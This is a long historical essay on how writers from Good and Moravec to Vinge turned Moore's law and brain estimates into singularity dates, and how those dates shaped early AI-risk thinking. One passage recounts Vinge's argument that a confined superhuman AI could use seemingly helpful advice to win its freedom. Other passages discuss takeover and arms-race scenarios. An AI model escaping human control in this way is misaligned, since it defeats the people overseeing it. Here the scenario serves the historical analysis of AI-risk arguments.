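# Singularity dates drawn from computing trends, and the urgency they gave early AI risk work

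## Turning a computing trend into a date

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change that people can no longer follow or predict. From the 1970s to the 2000s, a handful of writers predicted the year it would arrive, or the year of the human-level machine they expected shortly before it. Their dates included 2010, 2029, 2030 and 2045. They usually measured how fast computing power was growing, estimated how much of it would match a human brain, and extended the trend until it reached that level. Some of the first people to fear that AI could end in catastrophe planned their work around such dates.

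People feared thinking machines before anyone used computing trends to predict when they would arrive. Alan Turing said in 1951 that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The British mathematician I. J. Good added the mechanism that most later writers relied on. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and the first such machine "ultraintelligent". In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

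In a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) collected the dates Good offered over the years. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved that date to 1994, give or take ten years. The machine was then 24 years away, slightly further off than the 20 years he had guessed in 1959. Good presented these dates as personal guesses with wide margins and did not extrapolate them from a trend.

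### The people who used the dates

Most of the people who worried early about AI risk met through a mailing list. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Max More and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They promoted a form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death. The Extropians email list opened in 1991, and More described it in *Extropy Institute information* (1997) as the Institute's most popular service. The *Extropians* archive for August 2000 holds 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day. The earliest arguments are mostly lost. In *Re: Nextropians* (1999), Yudkowsky reacted with mock fury to the news that nobody had archived the list's first years, when only paying members could read it.

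For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson, a regular on the list, invited 34 people in 1998 to comment on the ideas of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist most associated with the word "singularity". The invitees, who give a good picture of the circle, included the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then 18, Good, and Eric Drexler. Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build objects atom by atom. Many on the list expected such machines soon, so AI was not the only technology they thought about. According to Bostrom, the machines could cure most disease and could also produce vast arsenals very quickly.

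In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The organisation is now known for its warnings, but its official mission, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was originally to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that its long-term purpose was to implement the Singularity directly. The Institute wanted a benevolent "seed AI", a program that would start out less capable than people but be designed to improve itself repeatedly.

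A small community produced a large share of the published dates. Muehlhauser attributed 18 of the 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI in one collection to a "tight-knit group of futurists" who emerged in the 1990s around the Extropians mailing list and a later one, SL4. But contractors working with MIRI assembled the collection, so the group may be overrepresented in it.

### The formula

Most of the dates were based on Moore's law. In 1964 Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points showing how many components fitted on a chip at the lowest cost per component. The line implied a doubling every 12 months and about 65,000 components by 1975. The industry reached that number, and in 1975 Moore slowed the projected pace to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. Strictly,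 the law is about components on a chip, but futurists used the name more loosely for a doubling of computing power per dollar every one to two years.

Turning such a trend into a date takes one line:

year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(required power ÷ present power)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the required speed divided by the current speed. Suppose a computer in the year 2000 performs 10^12 operations per second, a brain's work takes 10^15, and computing power doubles every 18 months. Computers need to become a thousand times faster, which is almost exactly ten doublings. That takes 15 years, so the predicted date is 2015.

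The brain estimate is the least certain number in the calculation. Moravec, for example, got his by scaling up from the retina. But if the estimate is too low by a factor of a hundred, and the brain's work really takes 10^17 operations per second, computers need only 6.6 more doublings, or ten years, and the date slips to 2025. A critic could be right about neurons and synapses and still move the date by only a decade, which is a large part of why such dates looked robust.

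Errors in the doubling time are less forgiving, because they multiply the entire wait. Here are the dates for the same machine in 2000, to the nearest year:

| Operations per second required | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
| 10^17 | 2017 | 2025 | 2033 |
| 10^19 | 2023 | 2035 | 2047 |

Moore's own two figures, from 1965 and 1975, are the outer columns. They put the middle row 16 years apart.

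The robustness also depends on the trend lasting. If doubling had stopped in 2015, computers would have reached 10^15 but not 10^17. The Computer History Museum's account of the law's later history quotes Moore as saying in 2003 that "No exponential change continues forever". A ten-year error, such as 2025 instead of 2015, is small for a historian of the century but matters to a new institute deciding whether to hire programmers this year.

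For a long time, almost all forecasts of human-level AI were based on computing trends. By the mid-1970s, most AI researchers had stopped predicting dates because their early forecasts had been too optimistic. Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power to the level of a brain. Chips kept improving while AI programs disappointed, so people who based their forecasts on chips had no reason to be discouraged.

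### Curves that reach infinity

An exponential curve has a finite value in every year, so a forecaster using one has to choose the level of computing that counts as the singularity. Other calculations use curves that reach infinity, and the mathematics determines the date when they do.

The classic case concerns people, not computers. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the ordinary growth equation, dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a its growth rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. For most animals a falls as crowding increases, and growth levels off. Humans, they argued, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping itself alive, and a would rise with N. They tried a = a₀N^(1/k), which leads to

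N = K ÷ (t₀ − t)^k

As t approaches t₀, the denominator goes to zero and the population goes to infinity. They called t₀ "doomsday". They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got k = 0.990, a typical error of about 7 percent, and a t₀ of 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years.

Unlike an exponential, this curve has a doubling time that shrinks in proportion to the time remaining. Because k is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that about 17, then 8, then 4. An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into 67 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that by the end of 2025 the population should have been doubling every six months.

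The exact date, Friday, 13 November 2026, was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that the whole paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected some control mechanism to stop the growth. The text largely supports this. Its last pages propose a "peoplo-stat" that would hold families to just above two children, though von Foerster and his two co-authors warned that establishing one would be extraordinarily difficult.

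The curve itself was serious, and it fit the population totals well for decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was larger than the curve predicted. Shendruk dates the population's divergence from the curve to the 1990s. But Alexander (2019), in *1960*, points out that population growth began to slow in the 1960s, so the totals kept matching the formula for some thirty years after the mechanism behind it had broken down. This is a reason to doubt that a good fit to past data shows the process behind it is still running.

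Von Foerster and colleagues argued that their doomsday date was robust because earlier estimates would have come progressively closer to it. With the population figures of the day, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these estimates converged on the date implied by the formula, and their convergence did not establish that people would go on having children at the required rate.

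Singularity writers told a similar story about machines. In Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, a guide for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about, an AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next in half the time. If the first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes nine, and the whole infinite series is over in three years. This works only if thinking is the sole bottleneck. Somebody still has to build and test each chip, which is why Worley brought in nanotechnology to do the manufacturing. The story also contains no calendar. It gives the length of the runaway but not the start, and for the start a writer had to go back to the first formula or simply guess. (Ray Kurzweil's 2045 needs no infinity at all: it comes from extending computing power to a level far above one brain.)

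### What the sums leave out

A date drawn from hardware trends leaves out the software. The information theorist Claude Shannon saw this problem in 1963, before there was a Moore's law to extrapolate. Even with ten billion circuit elements, Shannon wrote, nobody would "know how to connect them up to simulate a brain". John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and might take anywhere from five to 500 years. Muehlhauser quotes both. McCarthy's range accurately reflected how little anyone knew about when an insight would arrive, though it was far less precise than a date like 2015. The Singularity Institute itself later described AI as primarily a software problem, and not one "that will fall to Moore's Law".

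One reply was that enough hardware could substitute for insight. Worley thought that by 2040 at the latest, people could find the right program by brute force, using an evolutionary search to try out code until something worked. That may be true, but the formula would then have to use the computing power needed for the search, which Worley did not estimate and which may be vastly more than the power of one brain.

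Because the software doesn't exist yet, a date drawn from hardware trends can be too early or too late. It is too early if the programs aren't ready when the hardware is. Worley also reported that some Singularitarians thought the hardware of the day was already sufficient. In their view, the hardware date had already passed and couldn't be used to predict when the program would come.

The other gap is the budget, which "present power" leaves unstated. A figure of 10^12 operations per second describes a machine at some price. If many chips can share the problem, a government willing to spend a thousand times as much starts ten doublings ahead and reaches the required power 15 years sooner, which in the worked example would have been 2000. Every date of this kind therefore assumes a budget, whether or not its author mentions one. Good gave a cost estimate with the 1962 guess, roughly $500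 million, within a factor of ten either way.

The trend also depends on money and effort. Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, said in 2002, "We don't adhere to Moore's Law for the hell of it." Chip makers treated the curve as a schedule and spent what was needed to keep up with it.

The von Foerster curve has different omissions. It doesn't account for people deciding to have fewer children, which could prevent the doomsday it predicts. The projection of a runaway processor has the same weakness if the processor's designers, its owners or a government can decide to stop.

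### Forecast, deadline and target date

Moore's line began as a forecast of what would probably happen, and the industry turned it into a target date, a year by which people want a job done. The two are easy to confuse because both are given as years. A forecast is wrong if the event doesn't happen on time, but a team that misses a target may have been wrong only about its own speed. A deadline is the year by which someone has to act to prevent some harm. If one laboratory expects a careless rival to finish in 2015, then 2015 is a forecast about the rival and a deadline for the laboratory, which may set itself a target of 2012.

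The years Good gave were all forecasts. The urgency in his 1965 paper comes from a sentence with no year in it: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (from organism.earth's page of Good quotations).

Worley's guide mixes different kinds of forecasts, with dates ranging from "now" to about 2030. Worley reported that most Singularitarians agreed that if 2030 passed without a Singularity, an existential disaster had probably prevented it. This shows remarkable trust in a forecast, since they would treat a missed date as evidence of catastrophe and hardly at all as evidence against the forecasters. Worley wanted the Singularity as soon and as safely as possible because people were dying every day who might otherwise live, which is a reason to hurry whether the formula gives 2015 or 2025.

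## Hans Moravec's dates for human-level machines, 1974–1998

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, first estimated a date for human-level machines in 1974 and kept revising it into the late 1990s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explained how he arrived at each date.

### From an Apollo project to a personal computer

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to make a computer see in stereo. The laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) and couldn't do even this in real time. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, believed existing computers were fast enough and the field was short of ideas, but Moravec thought it needed faster ones. He estimated the number of switching operations in a brain, compared them with switching in computer circuits, and got roughly 10^12 operations per second, a million times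 the PDP-10's speed.

In 1974 Moravec charted transistor prices, which were falling a hundredfold per decade, or by half every 18 months. Intel had started to sell a whole processor on a chip. Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire a million of these together and produce a machine with the power of a brain in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, defended the ten-year estimate with an analogy to flight. Designing an aircraft around a feeble engine is "heartbreakingly difficult", but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can then refine the wings by experiment. In his view, AI researchers were spending years on clever shortcuts because they lacked computing power.

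No Apollo project for AI appeared. By the end of the 1970s Moravec was assuming an effort more like the one that went into the weapons laboratories, and his estimate of the wait for human-level machines grew to about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he had also stopped expecting an AI supercomputer. His 1988 book *Mind Children* forecast when a machine that a researcher could afford would reach human level, and *Robot*, ten years later, forecast when a personal computer would.

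| When | Operations per second for a brain | Machine assumed | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Apollo-scale project, a few billion dollars | about 1984 | |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer, weapons-laboratory effort | late 1990s | Smaller budget |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 | Far smaller budget, higher brain estimate |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | about 2030 | Smaller budget, higher brain estimate, faster fall in prices |

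Most of the slippage in Moravec's dates came from the budget, because he first asked when a determined government could build the hardware and later asked when anyone could buy it. If "a few billion" means $3 billion and prices halve every 18 months throughout, moving from $3 billion to $1,000 takes 21.5 halvings, or 32 years. The hundredfold rise in his estimate of the brain's computing power adds another ten. Together they move the date from 1984 to 2026, which is close to where Moravec ended up.

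Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. In the late 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach a trillion operations per second in about 20 years, and in 1998 the largest ones could do a few trillion. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion, the *Mind Children* figure for a brain. But human-level AI didn't arrive either time, and each time Moravec had already raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain. He also argued that physicists needed the big machines, and that nobody would tie one up "to develop one ersatz-human" when real humans were cheap and plentiful. That is plausible, but it also meant that no supercomputer, however powerful, could count as evidence against him.

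In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (November 1998), the website Robot Books pointed out that *Mind Children* had put human-level robots forty years away, and that ten years later they were still forty years away. Moravec replied that the date for sufficient hardware had moved closer, from 2030 on the curve in *Mind Children* to about 2025 on the curve in his second book. For the robots, he allowed ten years for each of four generations, comparable to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human, a pace he called "rather leisurely". He said the work would take him another forty years, though "vigorous young developers" might do it in under thirty. He therefore expected human-level robots later than the hardware they needed, a distinction that most people who quoted him dropped.

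### The retina calculation

The figure of 10^14, which Nick Bostrom later used in a forecast of his own, comes from scaling up a small piece of the nervous system that biologists understand well. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a chapter of *Robot*, went through the steps. The retina is a sheet of about 100 million neurons at the back of the eye. Its output leaves through a million nerve fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs can do a comparable job, and they need about 100 instructions for each detection. So to match a retina takes

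1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec's ratio of brain size to retina size is approximate. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain only 30,000 times larger. The difference between the two ratios is about a factor of three, or less than two doublings of computer power.

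A more serious assumption is that programs for the rest of the brain can be about as efficient as those for edge detection. Dividing 100 million MIPS among the brain's 100 billion neurons gives each 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a neuron. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. Such programs existed for edge detection, but nobody had written them for the rest of the brain.

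Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. An ordinary computer would need 3 million MIPS to examine positions as fast as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. That is one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But no one had measured that efficiency, and one third or one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the check adds very little support for his estimate.

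The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg raised better objections in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), in which Robin Hanson also took part. The retina is flat, highly optimised and repetitive, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. Sandberg also preferred to scale by the number of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina and lowers the requirement to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but the arithmetic makes it too large. A separate estimate, based on the links between columns of cortical cells and the rate at which they fire, gave 10 billion MIPS.

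Moravec had scaled by neuron count in *Mind Children*. He now defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so brains should get the most computing out of each cubic centimetre. He couldn't say whether the retina packs in more or less computing than the rest of the brain. Sandberg's extremes differ by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, they put the hardware about ten years before or after Moravec's date, which weakens his forecast but doesn't invalidate it.

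### Does hardware set the pace of AI?

A hardware forecast can date human-level AI only if software keeps pace. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that it does, because AI programs improve at about the rate at which their developers get faster machines. Vision programs could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, track a grey patch with 10, and follow a road with 100. Programs that read print became good when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

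AI had disappointed nearly everyone since 1960 even though computers had improved enormously, which was an obvious objection to Moravec's forecasts. He replied that AI researchers hadn't had the improved computers, and he thought the field had in effect stood still for thirty years and only just begun to move. From 1960 to 1990, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the machine behind a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, so researchers used cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones. In the 1960s 1 MIPS cost a few million dollars, by the mid-1980s a workstation with that power cost about $10,000, and in 1990 it cost $1,000. After that there was "no need to go any lower", and the power available to a program began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

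Hanson asked which computers determined how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's computer, AI could be sped up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the best machine that any researcher could use, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had had more than 1 MIPS, but Hanson recalled that some had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors. Hanson also suspected that Moravec's examples were biased. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because those fields needed fast computers. They chose problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, where there was no reason to expect progress to follow the hardware.

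Moravec had a good answer about the machines. He had spent part of 1992 trying to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of it, while his desktop computer ran at 20. He was more evasive about firing people. He said that giving all the equipment to one researcher in a hundred would gain about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that the remaining researchers would still have ten times as much computing each, so by Moravec's reasoning the firings would still speed up progress.

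Moravec then built a small model of how the mix of researchers and hardware affects the date. It starts with a thousand researchers, each with a 100-MIPS workstation. Each researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does each workstation. The price of computing halves every year, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS. If the funder keeps all the researchers, they reach full AI in year 20. If the funder fires seven in eight and spends the savings on hardware, the date is year 17. With only ten researchers, each using a $10-million-a-year supercomputer, it is year 14. Moravec didn't believe the last result. He thought that discoveries depend on luck, that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", and that ten people couldn't get through enough trial and error in the time.

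That concedes a good deal, because if the number of attempts matters as well as the speed of the machines, a forecaster must also estimate how many attempts AI will take, and graphs of computer prices don't show that. Hanson wanted an equation relating successful trials to researchers and computing power. He added that if any number of researchers could work together without getting in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec made only the weaker claim that computing power was what held AI back under the conditions of the time. His main answer to the question about knowledge was a hope that a large commercial robot industry would do the necessary experiments and gather the data.

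Another commentator, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, extended the argument beyond what Moravec had intended. He guessed that with reprogrammable chips at $20 each, an engineer could add Deep Blue's power to a desktop computer for less than $6,000 and use it for much more than chess. If so, the hardware for human-level AI already existed in 1998 and the rest was "merely" programming. By Moravec's figures, human-level AI would take about thirty such machines, which a laboratory could still easily afford.

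### Yudkowsky's criticism

Twenty-three years later, Yudkowsky (2021) returned to these forecasts through an invented dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. An imaginary Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010, and Yudkowsky explains why no one could know this. The date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power they need to build an AI with that knowledge. The more people know, the less computing power they need. AI arrives when the rising available power meets the falling required power, and Moravec could project only the available power.

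Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a mock law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end, because nobody knows the minimum IQ today. On this view, a careful study of the retina doesn't help much, because engineers would probably find a way to produce intelligence with fewer operations than the brain uses, and nobody in 1988 could know when.

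In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the treatment of Moravec uncharitable and probably a misreading. Christiano thought that Moravec, in the book, expected AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, pointed to a reading in which Moravec predicted 2028.

*Mind Children* bears the defenders out on the year. Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach the necessary 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would do so by 2030. A heading promises human equivalence in forty years, which is 2028, and a further passage describes the robot that will work alongside people in half a century. So 2010 was a date for expensive hardware, and Yudkowsky made it the date for AI. (Moravec's later recollection that the book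 assumed a $10,000 machine fits well enough. A ten-thousandfold fall in price over twenty years is tenfold every five, which puts the $10,000 machine in about 2025.)

Yudkowsky's argument still applies after the year is corrected, because the book has no graph of knowledge for 2028 either. Moravec relied instead on a claim he later defended against Hanson, that knowledge comes largely from running experiments on faster machines and so advances with the hardware. If that is right, the graph of computing power is a fair stand-in for both of the quantities Yudkowsky said were missing. Otherwise, the date is little more than a guess about software, despite the careful estimate of hardware.

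Moravec expected the wrong software methods to succeed, but he was right that methods would turn up once there was enough computing power to try them, which supports his side of the argument with Hanson. In 1998 he told Sandberg that methods more specialised than neural networks seemed much superior for robots, but neural networks turned out to work better. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), a Chinese account of a new interview with him, reports that he considers AI broadly on the track he laid out. It also reports that he had expected modular programs with hand-coded abilities and was surprised by how quickly networks trained on data could pass for human in conversation.

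But the method also determines how much computing a system needs. Modern networks need far more computing for training than for a single run, and a brain's operations per second measure only what is needed to run it. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list prepared for an interviewer, the essayist Gwern Branwen calls the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" and then asks whether Moravec would still extrapolate from the retina or would start from training instead. Yudkowsky excused Moravec on this point because hardly anyone in 1988 expected a huge separate training phase. By 1998 Moravec did expect one, writing that factories might train robot minds on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers and then copy the results into each robot. He never added the factory's supercomputer to the forecast, though it would have cost only about $1 million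 if a robot's brain cost $1,000.

### Successors, and no deadline

Moravec expected human-level machines to replace humanity, and he welcomed this. *Mind Children*, as quoted on organism.earth, describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said that robots could be as smart as people by 2040 and would eventually make humans in their present form extinct. He called this "the best thing we could hope for". He told Robot Books that producing such offspring was the most exalted role he could imagine for the human race, and that people who chose to stagnate instead would be "tragic failures".

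Moravec did see work to do in the meantime. He expected companies to own the first intelligent machines, and he thought people could use their head start to make the machines "tame", so that their most basic motive was to support humans. In the *Wired* interview he said that designing these machines, and the corporate laws to control them, would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". But he left the job to the best minds of the 21st century in general and gave no date for it. He seems to have expected this work to give humanity a long and comfortable retirement, after which machines spreading back towards Earth from space would transform everything in their way. He told *Wired*, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions."

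Moravec also did not think anyone could slow the development of machines. He expected competition between individuals, companies and countries to keep them improving about as fast as possible. He told Robot Books that stopping this had become practically impossible 10,000 years earlier, when the first agricultural civilisations began to compete. He preferred to steer the development. He saw no need for a deadline because he regarded the replacement of humans by their "mind children" as ordinary succession between generations. For the following decade, he planned to work on utility robots for the mass market, which he thought were about five years away.

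The tame machines depended on people being able to write motives into them. According to Huxiu, Moravec now thinks people are even less able to constrain AI than he had supposed, because neural networks get their abilities from data. He still expects humans to make way for AI, and still doesn't consider that an evil.

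## Vernor Vinge's 2005–2030 window

Vernor Vinge took his hardware curve from Moravec's *Mind Children* but was far less comfortable than Moravec about where it led. Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The paper predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." By the Singularity he meant the arrival of minds greater than human, rather than any number of ordinary inventions, and he thought people would then have to discard their existing models of the future.

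### Why he gave a window

Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces might become so intimate that a person with a computer counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three depended largely on better hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. He based his forecast mainly on that curve.

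Vinge gave the window in response to the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated indefinitely, so Vinge named calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't attach a probability to this range. It also doesn't quite match his thirty-year forecast, which, counted from 1993, ends in 2023.

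Vinge's paper does not calculate either year. The closest it comes is to report expert opinion from an August 1992 workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, held by Thinking Machines Corporation, which made the Connection Machine. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window falls inside that range. But he also expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only when hardware was "substantially more powerful" than a brain. If hardware matched the brain late in Moravec's range, those machines would come after 2030. Vinge must have been counting on earlier hardware or on one of the other routes, and he did treat the number of routes as a reason for confidence.

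### What would have counted against him

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Some workshop participants thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computing than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap closes in 15 years, by 2007. A gap of ten billion closes after about 33 doublings, or 50 years, around 2042.

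Vinge concluded that the larger gap might prevent the Singularity altogether, rather than just delay it until 2042. Hardware would keep improving only if engineers could automate more and more of the design work. If they failed, performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving the world with some very powerful machines that never woke up.

Vinge later came to think that software was the likelier obstacle. In his 1998 replies to commentators, he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of the hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software could do. He admitted that he hadn't defined effectiveness, and he didn't assert that the law was true, but he suggested judging it by how programming developed. If programming remained a deterministic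 branch of engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If programmers of very powerful machines turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. This was a better test than watching chip performance, because hardware forecasts leave out software.

Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the paper with notes he had written in 2003, called software complexity the strongest argument against the Singularity and said he had missed it in his original passage on failure. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity was, and explained how software failure could lead to hardware failure. If software projects can't make use of faster machines, customers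 stop demanding them and manufacturers relax their schedules. Moore's law then fails even though no one has reached a physical limit.

None of this moved the window, which still has four years to run at the end of 2026. In 2003 Vinge called it reasonable, and Vinge (2010) kept it when friends asked whether the world was on schedule. Yet in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told programmers "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and recommended planning around several scenarios instead. By then he was describing the Singularity as the most likely outcome that wasn't a catastrophe, which could still give it quite a low probability if catastrophes were likely enough.

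### Bans, confinement and rules

Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, no one could prevent it. He wrote that progress towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

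This argument doesn't depend on a near date. If automation gives its owners an advantage and a ban restrains only those who obey it, the others will get ahead whether the machine is expected in 2030 or 2300. A near date would support a different argument, that governments don't have time to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections, but Vinge didn't make it. An early arrival might even make inspection easier. Moravec expected the first computers with a brain's power to cost millions of dollars, and a government can watch a few expensive machines more easily than cheap ones on desks across the country. Falling prices make a ban harder to enforce over time, so anyone who wants to try one has a reason to start early.

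Competition alone may not support the argument either. Ordinary automation helps whoever owns it, but Vinge thought a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Anyone who believed this would see little advantage in building one first. The argument therefore works only if competitors don't share this belief or can't tell which advance will be the fatal one. Vinge gave some support to the second possibility, because he expected the event to surprise even the researchers, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". That makes it hard to decide where a ban should draw the line, and competition worsens this problem but is only part of it.

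Vinge also never asked whether a ban could provide a useful delay. His conclusion is about who develops the technology first. If the best-funded laboratories obey the ban, the ones that ignore it may take years longer.

Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time, so the prisoner can work out "helpful advice" that will incidentally lead to freedom. The masters could refuse to act on any advice, but then they would have little reason to keep the prisoner. The example shows that a confined machine is riskier the more people use it, which is a weaker claim than Vinge's.

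Vinge's argument against building rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, doesn't depend on the date either. He thought this would fail for the same reason as a ban. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than unrestricted ones, and competitors would choose the more capable and dangerous kind.

Vinge still believed that people could influence the conditions in which the Singularity began. "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things", he wrote, though he wasn't sure what the right nudge would be. The date matters here because, if the event is only decades away, the people who will set those conditions are already at work and can't leave the problem to their descendants. Vinge admitted that he would sometimes have preferred to contemplate the Singularity from a thousand years away "instead of twenty".

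Vinge came to think that the outcome might depend on how long the transition took. In the 2003 notes, he distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman intelligence takes control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or more than a century. Planning would be very difficult in a hard takeoff and much easier in a soft one. He had already told the 1998 commentators that he expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one. His worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race, which he thought "might be a real extinction event". Two states, each convinced that the first to reach superhuman intelligence would win permanently, would spy on each other with steadily improving technology until, in the final hours, both took enormous risks.

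Someone who expects rivals to ignore a ban on AI could easily conclude that good people should build it first. Vinge did not call for such a race, but Yudkowsky soon planned to finish an AI before nanotechnology arrived.

### Improving people instead

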